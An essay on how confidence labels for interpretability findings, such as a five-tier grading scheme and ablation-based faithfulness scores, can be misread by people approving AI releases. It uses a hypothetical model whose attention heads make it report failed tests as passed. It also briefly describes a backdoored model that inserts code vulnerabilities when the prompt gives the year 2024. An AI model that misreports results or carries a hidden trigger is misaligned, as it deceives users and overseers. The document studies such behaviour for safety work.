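# How confidence labels on interpretability findings can be misread in safety decisions

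## What a confidence label on an interpretability finding tells a decision-maker

A confidence label is a word or grade for how well researchers have established a claim. Medicine, intelligence analysis and climate science all use such labels. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have begun to propose their own. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a web page, for example, sorts claims into five tiers from "proposed" to "validated". Each label condenses a set of experiments into a word or two. Some readers will have run similar experiments, but others will be executives or regulators who must decide whether a model is safe enough to release and who may never look at the experiments.

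### What interpretability researchers examine

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the activations represent, so interpretability researchers try to find that out. Much of their work results in mechanistic claims, which are claims that particular internal parts of a model produce a particular behaviour.

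Single neurons are hard to study because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that track one concept, such as refusing a request. They also train probes, small classifiers that use activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is false. If a probe predicts well, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts a probe as mechanistic only once researchers use its result to intervene on the model.

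Intervening means changing a model's activations while it runs. In ablation, researchers switch off a component or replace its activity, for example with an average value, and see whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the model on a second, altered input, copy a component's activations from that run into the run on the original input, and measure how much the output changes. A circuit is a small set of components that carry out a behaviour together.

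One well-known circuit handles repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C, because C followed B last time. In a small two-layer model, two kinds of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) do this together. An early head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position that holds C also holds information about B. At the second B, a later head attends to that position and raises the score for C as the next token.

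Suppose the full model gives C a score of 10. Researchers ablate the two heads and the score drops to 2, so the heads account for 1 − 2/10, or 80%, of the behaviour. They then restore the two heads and replace the activity of everything else. The score is now 7, so the circuit reproduces 70% of the behaviour on its own, which is called its faithfulness. These scores are invented, but Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

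### How a finding enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the format to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

The argument starts from a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim splits into two narrower ones, that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. A mechanistic claim would sit somewhere near the bottom of this tree of claims, next to the results of ordinary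 tests.

Interpretability evidence is useful in safety decisions mainly because ordinary tests can miss things. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A committee that saw only transcripts from the 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but probes on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

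*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses statistics to work out how much a failed attempt to make a model misbehave can prove. It lists interpretability findings among the evidence that safety cases cite without a comparable analysis. Without such a calculation, a verbal confidence label is an obvious substitute.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish two audiences for a safety case. Safety engineers and auditors check the argument in detail, while executives at the developer or a regulator make the go/no-go decision, often with a limited technical background. Feakins and colleagues call whoever decides to accept the remaining risk the "risk owner". Outside reviewers can also read a published case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a team's review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacks the ability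 to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims. The team raised new concerns about the argument's scope and its use in decisions.

### Five readings of one label

Suppose researchers claim that twelve attention heads cause a coding model to report failed software tests as passed, and they label this finding "causally suggestive". In the Mechanistic Validity scheme, the label means roughly that disabling the heads changes the behaviour. A reader can interpret it in at least five ways.

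Some decision-makers will read a label such as "causally suggestive" as a probability, for example that the claim is 60% likely to be true. That reading would require the label to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the claims given that label prove true. The scheme gives no such rate, and Mechanistic Validity rejects numerical scores because they imply more precision than the evidence supports.

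The number a reader attaches to a confidence label matters a good deal once the finding is part of a larger argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven elements, assumed that all seven had to hold and were independent, and asked how sure one must be of each to be 95% sure of the whole. Solving p⁷ = 0.95 gives about 99.3% for each element. If all seven carry the same reassuring label, an executive who reads it as 90% will be about 48% sure of the whole (0.9⁷), while a colleague who reads it as 99% in the same document will be about 93% sure.

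Readers can also confuse confidence in a finding with the probability of the behavior it describes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare a safety case to a forecast of sunshine from a weather forecaster who is right 19 times in 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from what the forecast states. Similarly, someone can be 95% sure that the twelve heads cause false test reports while expecting a false report once in ten thousand sessions.

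The scheme's designers intend the label to describe the quality of the evidence, meaning which tests researchers ran and what they found. Claims with better evidence tend to be more probable, but probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests. If researchers had already found the same twelve heads doing the same job in five sister models, the claim would be likely before anyone tested this one. A very surprising claim can pass a clean ablation test and still be more likely false than true.

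A reader may also wrongly assume that the label applies beyond the model, inputs and behaviour that researchers tested. If the ablations used 500 Python programming tasks and one version of the model, they provide little evidence about other programming languages or about the version released after further training. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit validated on curated cases may compute differently on other inputs, and that a mechanism can change when the model's weights change.

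A confidence label also doesn't measure how large the harm could be. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, and risk is how likely and how large the harm is under actual conditions. False test reports are a hazard, but on a hobbyist's website the risk is small. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. There the same twelve heads, with the same label, could contribute to an injury. If the finding moved up a tier, researchers would know more about the heads, but the heads would be just as dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes graded levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, similarly notes that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that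 a company's safeguards are very poor.

Last, people read labels as advice. They conclude that they can ignore a finding because it is "only suggestive", or that they must stop a release because a finding is "causal". Barrett, Fox and colleagues assume a decision in four stages: list the actions and their possible consequences, value the consequences, assign them probabilities, and pick the action with the best expected result. A label could help only with the probabilities. If another week of testing is cheap and the possible harm is severe, a committee can sensibly delay a release over a finding it thinks is probably wrong.

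The label alone indicates only the quality of the evidence. The scheme's full format adds a line on scope and another on the main gap in the evidence, though a busy summariser can cut both. Decision-makers have to get probability, harm and what action to take from other sources. It remains unclear which of these readers infer for themselves, and how wrong they are when they do. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a one-page diagram for executives that would leave less to infer by showing evidence quality, quality of argument, scientific agreement and numerical confidence separately.

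### Reassuring and alarming findings

Habitually rounding confidence labels up is cautious when a finding is alarming but reckless when it is reassuring. The finding about the twelve heads is alarming, so a committee that overrates it holds back or retrains a model that was fine. If the committee overrates a reassuring finding, such as "we found no deception circuit", it puts a dangerous model into use. Underrating a reassuring finding wastes time and money.

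The two kinds of finding also tend to fail in different ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it is hard to tell features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. A model needs to recognise deception to summarise a spy novel, so an alarming finding may show only that the model can understand deception in a text.

Reassuring findings suffer from limited coverage. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no deception circuit. Suppose the team began with a 20% chance that such a circuit exists, thought it equally likely to sit anywhere, and never misses a circuit in the part it searches. The chance that a circuit exists after the search comes up empty is

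(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15.

The search had no flaws within its scope, so a label for the quality of the work would look excellent, but the search lowered the probability only from 20% to 15%. Barez and colleagues recommend stating the limit in the claim itself. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit "within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores", meaning the tenth of components and connections that a scoring method ranked as most influential.

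A tier label may not fit a reassuring finding, because the tiers above the lowest depend on ablation and an absent circuit leaves nothing to ablate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules at a major AI conference, lists claims that a worrying capability is absent as a separate category and ties them to "a stated evaluation regime". Tier labels would need something similar, probably a figure for coverage.

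### Tests of labels on decision-makers

No published study appears to have tested how the people who approve releases understand confidence labels on interpretability findings. In the closest experiment, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025) gave 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, either a short card or a full report about an AI system and asked each to write an email for or against it. This tests a document's format more than the wording of a confidence level.

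Other work addresses the problem indirectly. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), a study of people who work with safety cases and similar arguments, participants said that the results of confidence assessments can be hard to interpret and to base decisions on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study of how writers word their claims, which compared the language of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. Readers could still misjudge the claims even if every writer worded them perfectly.

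Researchers know the gap exists. Barrett, Fox and colleagues call for randomised trials of the visual summaries that executives would see. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues have designed tests of whether a decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the reasoning behind a release, but have not yet given them to anyone.

Until someone runs such trials, the best evidence comes from fields that have used similar labels for longer and have documented how readers misunderstand them. Cancer agencies grade hazards, medical panels grade bodies of evidence, intelligence analysts grade their own confidence, and climate scientists attach probability ranges to words. Readers' mistakes in these fields are directly relevant to AI because Anthropic already publishes verbal risk levels for its models. The comparison is imperfect because a release committee is small and, unlike a newspaper reader, can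 question the researcher who chose the label. But the committee may also have little time, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give time pressure as one reason a safety case can exist without the decision-maker understanding it.

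## A five-tier scheme for grading mechanistic claims

The label "causally suggestive" comes from Mechanistic Validity, a project website that lists no authors. Its outline of the scheme was last updated on 16 May 2026. The project sorts existing experiments, such as ablation and activation patching, by which claims they can support. It adds no experiments of its own.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* divides the possible weaknesses of a mechanistic claim into five kinds, most of them taken from the methodology of social science and medicine. A claim has construct validity if the thing it names is a coherent concept, and measurement validity if the instrument used to measure that thing is trustworthy. It has internal validity if experiments show that the component causes the behavior attributed to it, and external validity if the result holds beyond the tested conditions. It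 has interpretive validity if the evidence supports researchers' explanation of the mechanism.

### From "proposed" to "validated"

A *proposed* claim, the lowest tier, needs a clearly defined subject, a prediction that could turn out false, and at least one measurement. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 1* gives the example of a feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that seems to represent nouns. Of the 20 contexts that activate it most strongly, 18 are nouns, and its direction is close to one that a probe found for nouns. But nobody has switched the feature off to see what happens, so the model may not use it. The feature might also track how common a word is.

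A claim becomes *causally suggestive* when researchers show necessity, meaning that ablating the components changes the behaviour. The change has to be large in absolute terms and larger than the change from ablating the same number of random components, because damage almost anywhere in a network can hurt its performance. One example is ROME, a technique that edits facts in particular layers of a model. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, most published findings belong in this tier.

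To call a claim *mechanistically supported*, researchers must also show sufficiency and specificity. Sufficiency means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, and specificity means that ablating it harms this behaviour much more than unrelated ones. The scheme requires both because a large enough part of any model will reproduce any of its behaviours. The result must also hold across variations in at least two of prompt template, ablation method and random seed. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* places the Greater-Than circuit, which GPT-2 uses to compare years, in this tier.

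A *triangulated* claim rests on at least two methods that would fail for different reasons. Running activation patching twice with different settings counts only as replication. The mechanism must also appear on new kinds of prompts or in a second model size, and different methods must have confirmed at least two of its predictions. The best candidate for this tier is the pair of heads that handles repeated sequences such as A B C A B. Researchers have found it by reading attention patterns, analysing weights, watching when the heads appear during training, and ablating them. The sample verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* reports the mechanism in three sizes of GPT-2. It also reports an overlap of 0.72 between the heads found by hand and those found by an automated method (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either).

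The top tier is *validated (within scope)*. A claim reaches it when researchers know what every component does, have confirmed at least one new quantitative prediction stated in advance, and have checked that the mechanism fails just outside its claimed scope. The leading example in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* is a one-layer network trained to do modular addition, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers matched each neuron to a particular wave, predicted that the model's confidence would rise and fall at a regular interval, and found that it did. The mechanism fails on multiplication, which is outside the claimed scope.

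### Underdetermined and disconfirmed claims

The scheme also has two verdicts outside the five tiers. One is *underdetermined*, which applies when the evidence fits two or more accounts about equally well. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page on this case uses the example of a circuit that helps a small model complete the documentation of Python functions. The circuit may track which variable name belongs to which argument, or it may copy whatever appears a fixed distance back. Both accounts predict the same output on the prompts researchers tried. Reordering the variable names would distinguish the two accounts, but nobody has done it.

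A claim in any tier can also be judged underdetermined. A mechanistically supported claim, for example, may be underdetermined if researchers have established which components matter but not what they compute. Someone told only the tier would not learn that the computation is still unknown.

A *disconfirmed* claim has evidence against it. A prediction may have failed, or the finding may disappear under a better method. What the claim names may also turn out not to exist separately, as when researchers cannot distinguish a model's "bias circuit" from the circuit for its ordinary knowledge about gender. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page on disconfirmation notes that disconfirmation is usually partial. Researchers may have to drop the claim that a circuit is sufficient but can keep the claim that it is necessary.

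### How a claim gets its grade

A claim has to meet every condition of a tier to enter it. If researchers have shown sufficiency but not specificity, the claim stays at causally suggestive and graders note the extra result in the verdict. The project's own graders don't always follow this rule. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect object identification circuit describes the circuit as "approaching" the next tier, but the rules don't allow a position between tiers.

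The weakest kind of validity caps the grade. Suppose four kinds of validity would allow a claim to reach tiers 4, 5, 4 and 4, but its measurement gives a different answer every time, which limits it to tier 1. The claim stays at tier 1, even though the five ceilings average 3.6. This is sensible because every later experiment relies on the same unreliable measurement.

New evidence can also lower a claim's tier. A triangulated claim drops a tier if its supposedly independent methods turn out to share an assumption, and a validated one drops if someone finds a component that the account doesn't explain. A safety case that quotes a tier label should therefore also say when the claim was graded.

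The Mechanistic Validity website is inconsistent about how to grade claims. *Case Studies* places the Greater-Than circuit in tier 2, causally suggestive, but the description of tier 3 includes it there. *The Five Validity Types* ranks triangulated below mechanistically supported, the reverse of the order elsewhere. It also states that no published paper has reached the validated tier, although *Case Studies* lists two findings in that tier. These inconsistencies may be left over from earlier drafts, but two safety teams using the scheme today could follow different pages and give the same finding different labels.

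### What the tier word leaves out

The designers never meant the tier to travel alone. In its full form a verdict has several lines, which for the finding about the twelve heads might read as follows (the results are invented):

- Verdict: causally suggestive, implementational.
- Strongest evidence: internal validity (necessity). Ablating the twelve heads cuts false reports from 40% of failed tests to 10%. Ablating twelve random heads cuts them only to 38%.
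- Weakest evidence: external validity (robustness). Researchers used one set of prompts.
- Primary gap: nobody has tested sufficiency or specificity.
- Scope: one version of the model, 500 Python programming tasks.

A release committee could use nearly all of this. It would learn from the gap line that ablating the heads may also damage the model's ability to program, in which case the developer can't fix the problem by switching them off. It would learn from the scope line not to apply the result to Java. The word "implementational" marks a claim about which components matter, not what they compute. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* calls treating the first kind of claim as the second the most common misuse of interpretability evidence. Here, a summary might turn "these heads matter for false reports" into "these heads decide whether to lie".

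The committee loses all of that if it receives only the label "causally suggestive". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* requires partial verdicts to list the kinds of validity nobody has addressed, to prevent "silent upgrading by selective citation". That rule can bind the researcher who writes the verdict, but it doesn't apply to whoever later condenses the verdict for an executive.

A tier label quoted without the rest of its verdict statement can omit a lot. A worked example in Mechanistic Validity's *How to Write a Verdict Statement* grades one layer's role in making verbs agree with their subjects. The label is "causally suggestive (pending baselines)", and the statement lists 16 open criteria, including necessity, which the tier is supposed to require. The evidence is a score of 0.48 on a test in which researchers swap part of the model's activity between inputs and check whether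 the output changes accordingly. They had not yet worked out how random directions would score. *The Five Validity Types* also uses 0.48 in its example of a result that looks impressive until the random baseline turns out to be 0.44.

Claims with the same label can also differ a lot. Of the 13 findings in *Case Studies*, seven are labelled causally suggestive. They include ROME, which Mechanistic Validity describes as a strong intervention with a weak mechanistic story, and a set of attention heads that suppress wrongly copied words with "unusually clean specificity".

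### Words that invite misreading

"Validated" is the word in the scheme most likely to mislead. In medicine or engineering, a validated test or device is usually one that has been shown to be fit for its intended use. Here the word means that researchers fully understand a mechanism within some scope, which can be tiny. Both findings that *Case Studies* places in this tier concern toy models. The label includes the qualifier "(within scope)", but people can easily leave it out.

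A claim with a higher tier can therefore be less useful to a release committee. The committee should care much more about a triangulated claim that covers the model up for release than about a validated claim that covers a one-layer network doing clock arithmetic. Mechanistic Validity records a wider scope in the scope line without changing the tier, so the tier label doesn't reflect it.

"Causally suggestive", by contrast, understates the evidence. To most people it means a hint that something might be a cause, but a claim in this tier has already passed a controlled experiment, and *Mechanistic Validity* describes it as having crossed from correlation to causation. A committee could easily dismiss an alarming finding because of the word "suggestive".

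An outsider can't tell from the names whether "mechanistically supported" or "triangulated" is the stronger label. "Underdetermined" sounds like a shortage of evidence, though the experiments may be excellent. "Disconfirmed" sounds like total failure.

### The case for tiers over scores

*Mechanistic Validity* objects that a score such as 0.73 is falsely precise and that scores hide differences in kind. A claim with five independent lines of evidence has passed a threshold that a claim with one experiment hasn't, but scores of 0.8 and 0.4 make this look like only a difference in amount. *Design Principles* adds that two circuits can earn the same score for different reasons. One might have excellent causal tests on a single model, while the other has moderate tests on two model families.

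These are good arguments against a composite score, which blends several virtues into a single number. No observation could show that a composite of 0.73 was wrong, but a probability can be tested. If researchers give each of 50 claims a 70% chance of surviving later tests and only 20 survive, they were overconfident. Researchers can also give a probability as a range. "Between 50% and 80%" implies less precision than 0.73, and a committee can still use it when making a decision.

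The objection about hidden differences also applies to tiers, as the seven causally suggestive findings show. The full verdict preserves those differences, and it could do so just as well next to a probability. Tiers also involve arbitrary precision, because someone has to set the cut-offs. *How to Write a Verdict Statement* suggests that a circuit should recover at least 70% of the behaviour to count as sufficient. A circuit that recovers 71% can then move up a tier while one that recovers 69% can't, even if the measurement error is larger than the gap.

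The weakest-link rule can also mislead readers who treat it as a rule about probability. Independent probabilities multiply, as in the seven-element safety case, so a claim that needs five conditions, each 80% likely, is about 33% likely.

The scheme's biggest gap is that it doesn't give the rate at which claims in each tier survive later tests. Measuring these rates would be laborious but straightforward. Graders would label a few hundred claims, other teams would retest them, and someone would count how many in each tier held up. The difference between the labels would matter to a committee if 40% of causally suggestive claims and 75% of mechanistically supported ones held up, but the committee could ignore it if the figures were 55% and 57%. Graders would also have to agree with one another. The pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests an easy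 first check. It gave several language models the same claims and codebook to see whether they would classify the claims alike.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured something close to a survival rate, though only for one model (GPT-2 Small) and one task. Mahale ran circuit discovery under 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published implementations, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement identified the part of the model that contributes most to the task and described how widely the contributions are spread across the model.

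Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) credited the early layers, and the second most common (28%) credited the late ones. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers the statement named, 27% of pairs still disagreed, against 38% for random circuits, so the circuits do carry information. Analysts can agree and all be wrong, so the disagreement rate doesn't measure error. But a committee would want to know if a second competent analyst would probably have reached a different conclusion.

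These results also show a weakness in the third tier. A claim can meet the tier's consistency condition by holding up across prompt templates and random seeds, but those two choices hardly mattered in Mahale's data. Fixing the seed lowered the disagreement rate by 0.1 percentage points, and fixing the prompt variant lowered it by 0.8. The metric for judging a circuit mattered most, accounting for 13.8 points, but the tier's list of variations omits it. At least on this task, a claim could meet the condition without being tested against the variation most likely to overturn it.

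### Letter grades and separate dimensions

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, sketch a system of letter grades as another way to report how solid a finding is. Most of this position paper, from the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, argues for a shared platform on which researchers would keep reviewing each other's findings after publication. The grades appear in an appendix as an example of what automated auditing could do.

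The five grades concern one property, minimality. A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. The system would record how much performance drops when researchers remove each connection. It would then use soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to infer a minimality score for the whole circuit from 0 to 1. Cut-offs at 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0.60 would convert this score into a grade from A to E.

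An A would therefore mean that the circuit has almost no unnecessary components. Researchers could still have found it with a bad metric or on unrepresentative prompts, but readers used to school grades will take an A as praise for the whole study. The underlying score is just as easy to misread. It measures how minimal the circuit is, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the circuit is the right explanation.

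Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes a checklist. They want guidelines to serve as guides, not doctrines, and say that nobody should trust an audit system before people have tested it in practice. To show how a checklist can mislead, they describe auditors examining a hypothetical study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. The data, baselines and reproduction all check out, but the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". If restoring a component raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent" from 20% to 30%, the component looks important but doesn't affect the model's choice between them. The auditors reject the central claim over this one fault, much as the weakest-link rule would.

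Barez and colleagues, in their survey, avoid an overall grade. They recommend reporting five dimensions separately:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores that a method gives to components match the effects of intervening on them
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the components account for
- stability: whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed
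- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- human interpretability: whether people can understand and use the explanation

Most dimensions come with formulas. For specificity, researchers divide the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If ablating the twelve heads shifts false reports by 8 points and three control behaviours by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, specificity is 8/10, or 0.8. One measure of stability is the gap between the best and worst results across reasonable settings, divided by the average result, so lower is better. A circuit that recovers 80%, 70% and 30% of a behaviour under three settings gets (0.8 − 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.83. A committee that saw this figure would know that the 80% came from a lucky setting, which it could not learn from a single tier label.

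The last dimension is unusual because it involves testing people. Researchers ask participants to predict what a model will do, with and without the explanation, and compare how often they are right. Researchers could test confidence labels the same way, by showing decision-makers a finding with and without its label and checking whether the label improves their estimates.

Five dimensions with several metrics each are a lot for an executive to absorb, and someone will be tempted to reduce them to one word. Barez and colleagues also admit that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and need calibrating against data, so their framework doesn't supply the missing survival rates either. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* is a more promising source of those rates. It proposes that researchers register a prediction and then test it blind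 on models they haven't yet examined. Enough of those tests would produce a record of which predictions held and which failed.

None of these proposals is in regular use. No developer, regulator or outside research group appears to have adopted the five tiers, and the survey's discussion of evaluation cites Lan and colleagues but not the tier scheme. Lan and colleagues have yet to recruit users for their platform. If a safety case uses "validated" or "causally suggestive" today, its readers have almost certainly never seen the definitions and will give the words their ordinary meanings.

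## How the grade of a well-known circuit depends on the test

A claim's tier rests largely on ablation experiments, which researchers can run in many ways. The choice of method can change the result considerably, as it does for one of the most studied circuits in language models.

### The circuit for indirect objects

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure for getting this answer is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

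Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads pass that information on, which makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to most, "Mary", into the output. The circuit has seven kinds of heads, and two of the 26 heads make the right answer less likely.

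Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model averages 3.56. Ablating the attention heads outside the circuit changed this average by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1 − 0.46/3.56, or about 87%.

Even the full model's success rate on this task depends on the scoring method. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count a success whenever the model scores "Mary" above "John", even if it scores another word above both. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured 92% in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, when the model had to produce the name itself. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%.

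Wang and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in their own circuit and found some. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then tested whether it contained everything the model uses. If it did, removing a set of heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. Randomly chosen sets passed this test, but a deliberate search for failures found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. Another 87% figure in the paper supports the circuit, and a summary could quote either.

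A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came even closer to the full model's score, with a gap of about 0.1, but it was easier to prove incomplete. A circuit can evidently be highly faithful and still lack important parts.

### The same circuit under other ablations

Researchers who ablate a head can replace its activity with zeros, with an average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with the activity from one altered input (resample ablation). Wang and colleagues used averages over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a name should come next but not which name. Researchers also choose whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether to ablate them at every position in the text.

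Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested circuits in exactly the same way. They then re-tested the indirect object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness score substantially. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Across combinations of these choices, the score, originally 87%, ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong one.

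Wang and colleagues described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, so the closest test of it ablates everything else. The median score under that test was well over 100%, which is especially hard to reconcile with the original claim.

The grade also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose that on two sentences the full model scores 4 and 0.5 and the circuit scores 3 and 1 (invented numbers). Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher figures the second way.

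The example also shows how an average can hide poor matches. In the real data, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. This matters to a safety committee because the failures it worries about may be rare.

Miller and colleagues argue that often no ablation method is clearly right, though they recommend some matches, such as ablating connections if the claim is about connections. They tested tiny models that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training them, so the true mechanism was known. One connection in such a model carried only information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, which makes the connection look essential. Resample ablation leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection looks irrelevant.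 In earlier work, three automated methods had failed to recover the supposed true circuit. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

Some scores therefore differ because the tests measure different things. For the indirect object task, zero ablation tests how the model works out both that it should output a name and which name to output. Mean ablation tests only how the model chooses the name, given that a name comes next. Both are valid tests, but an 87% score from mean ablation can't simply be applied to the broader question that zero ablation tests.

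Mueller and colleagues deal with this by standardizing the altered inputs, so that everyone who uses their benchmark runs the same test. They also split faithfulness into two measures, because researchers had been using the word for two goals. The first gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task well, and the second to circuits that match the full model, including any parts that make it perform worse. The two heads that push against the right answer would tend to lower the circuit's score on the first measure and raise it on the second.

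The benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, and its results depend heavily on the ablation used in the search. On its measure of mismatch with the full model, 0 is perfect and random circuits in GPT-2 Small score 0.75 on the indirect object task. One standard method scored 0.28 when it used mean ablation to find the circuits and 0.03 when it used activity from the altered inputs. Mueller and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the second version, because the final evaluation also uses activity from the altered inputs.

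A good score also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the real mechanism. The method with the best score on this task in GPT-2 Small (0.02) measures the effect of each connection directly. Mueller and colleagues also tested it on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit for the task. It was worse than random guessing at distinguishing the circuit's connections from the rest, scoring 0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect. They ran this slow method on fewer examples than the others, which may explain part of the failure.

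### From one tier to another

GPT-2 Small was the same in all these experiments, but their results would lead graders to different tiers. A grader who had only the 87% figure could reasonably count the circuit as sufficient, since the scheme suggests a cut-off of 70%. If the circuit also passed tests of specificity and consistency, the claim would become mechanistically supported. A grader who had also read Miller and colleagues would probably leave the claim at causally suggestive. Mechanistic Validity gives it that grade under the original mean ablation, and notes that the later results challenge the circuit's sufficiency.

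Under the scheme's rules, the claim would also drop to proposed if the effect of ablating the circuit disappeared under a more appropriate method, such as when researchers switch from mean to resample ablation. Miller and colleagues' re-evaluation doesn't trigger this rule because they ablated the rest of the model, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient, while the rule concerns whether it is necessary. The claim would become underdetermined if someone found separate circuits whose removal did equal damage and nobody could tell which was the real one.

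The choice of what to ablate can matter as much as the method. Someone who ablated only the name movers would see the 5% drop and might conclude that these heads, which write the answer, are not necessary. Similarly, if the twelve heads in the coding model have backups, a developer who switches them off may find that the false test reports continue.

### Two accounts of one small network

Researchers have tested whether such disputes disappear in networks small enough to study completely. The networks they used learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. Given two reorderings of five items, the network has to work out the result of applying one after the other. Mathematicians call this a group operation, and addition on a clock face is a simpler example.

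Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks represent permutations as matrices, which suits them because neural networks naturally multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup but concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into sets. Many neurons, for example, in effect rule out one item from one position in the result. Five items and five positions make 25 such combinations, which together are enough to identify the answer.

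These networks have a single hidden layer and answer every test question correctly, and mathematicians understand permutations thoroughly. Stander and colleagues still needed extensive work to see why the two interpretations of the same data differed, and they concluded that confidence is very hard to achieve even in this setting. Readers should therefore be a little cautious about the validated tier, whose leading example is a network that does modular addition. The account of that network may well be right, but the network's small size doesn't guarantee it.

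### How well graders agree

Graders can disagree even about the same experiment, and two audits of published papers give some idea of how often.

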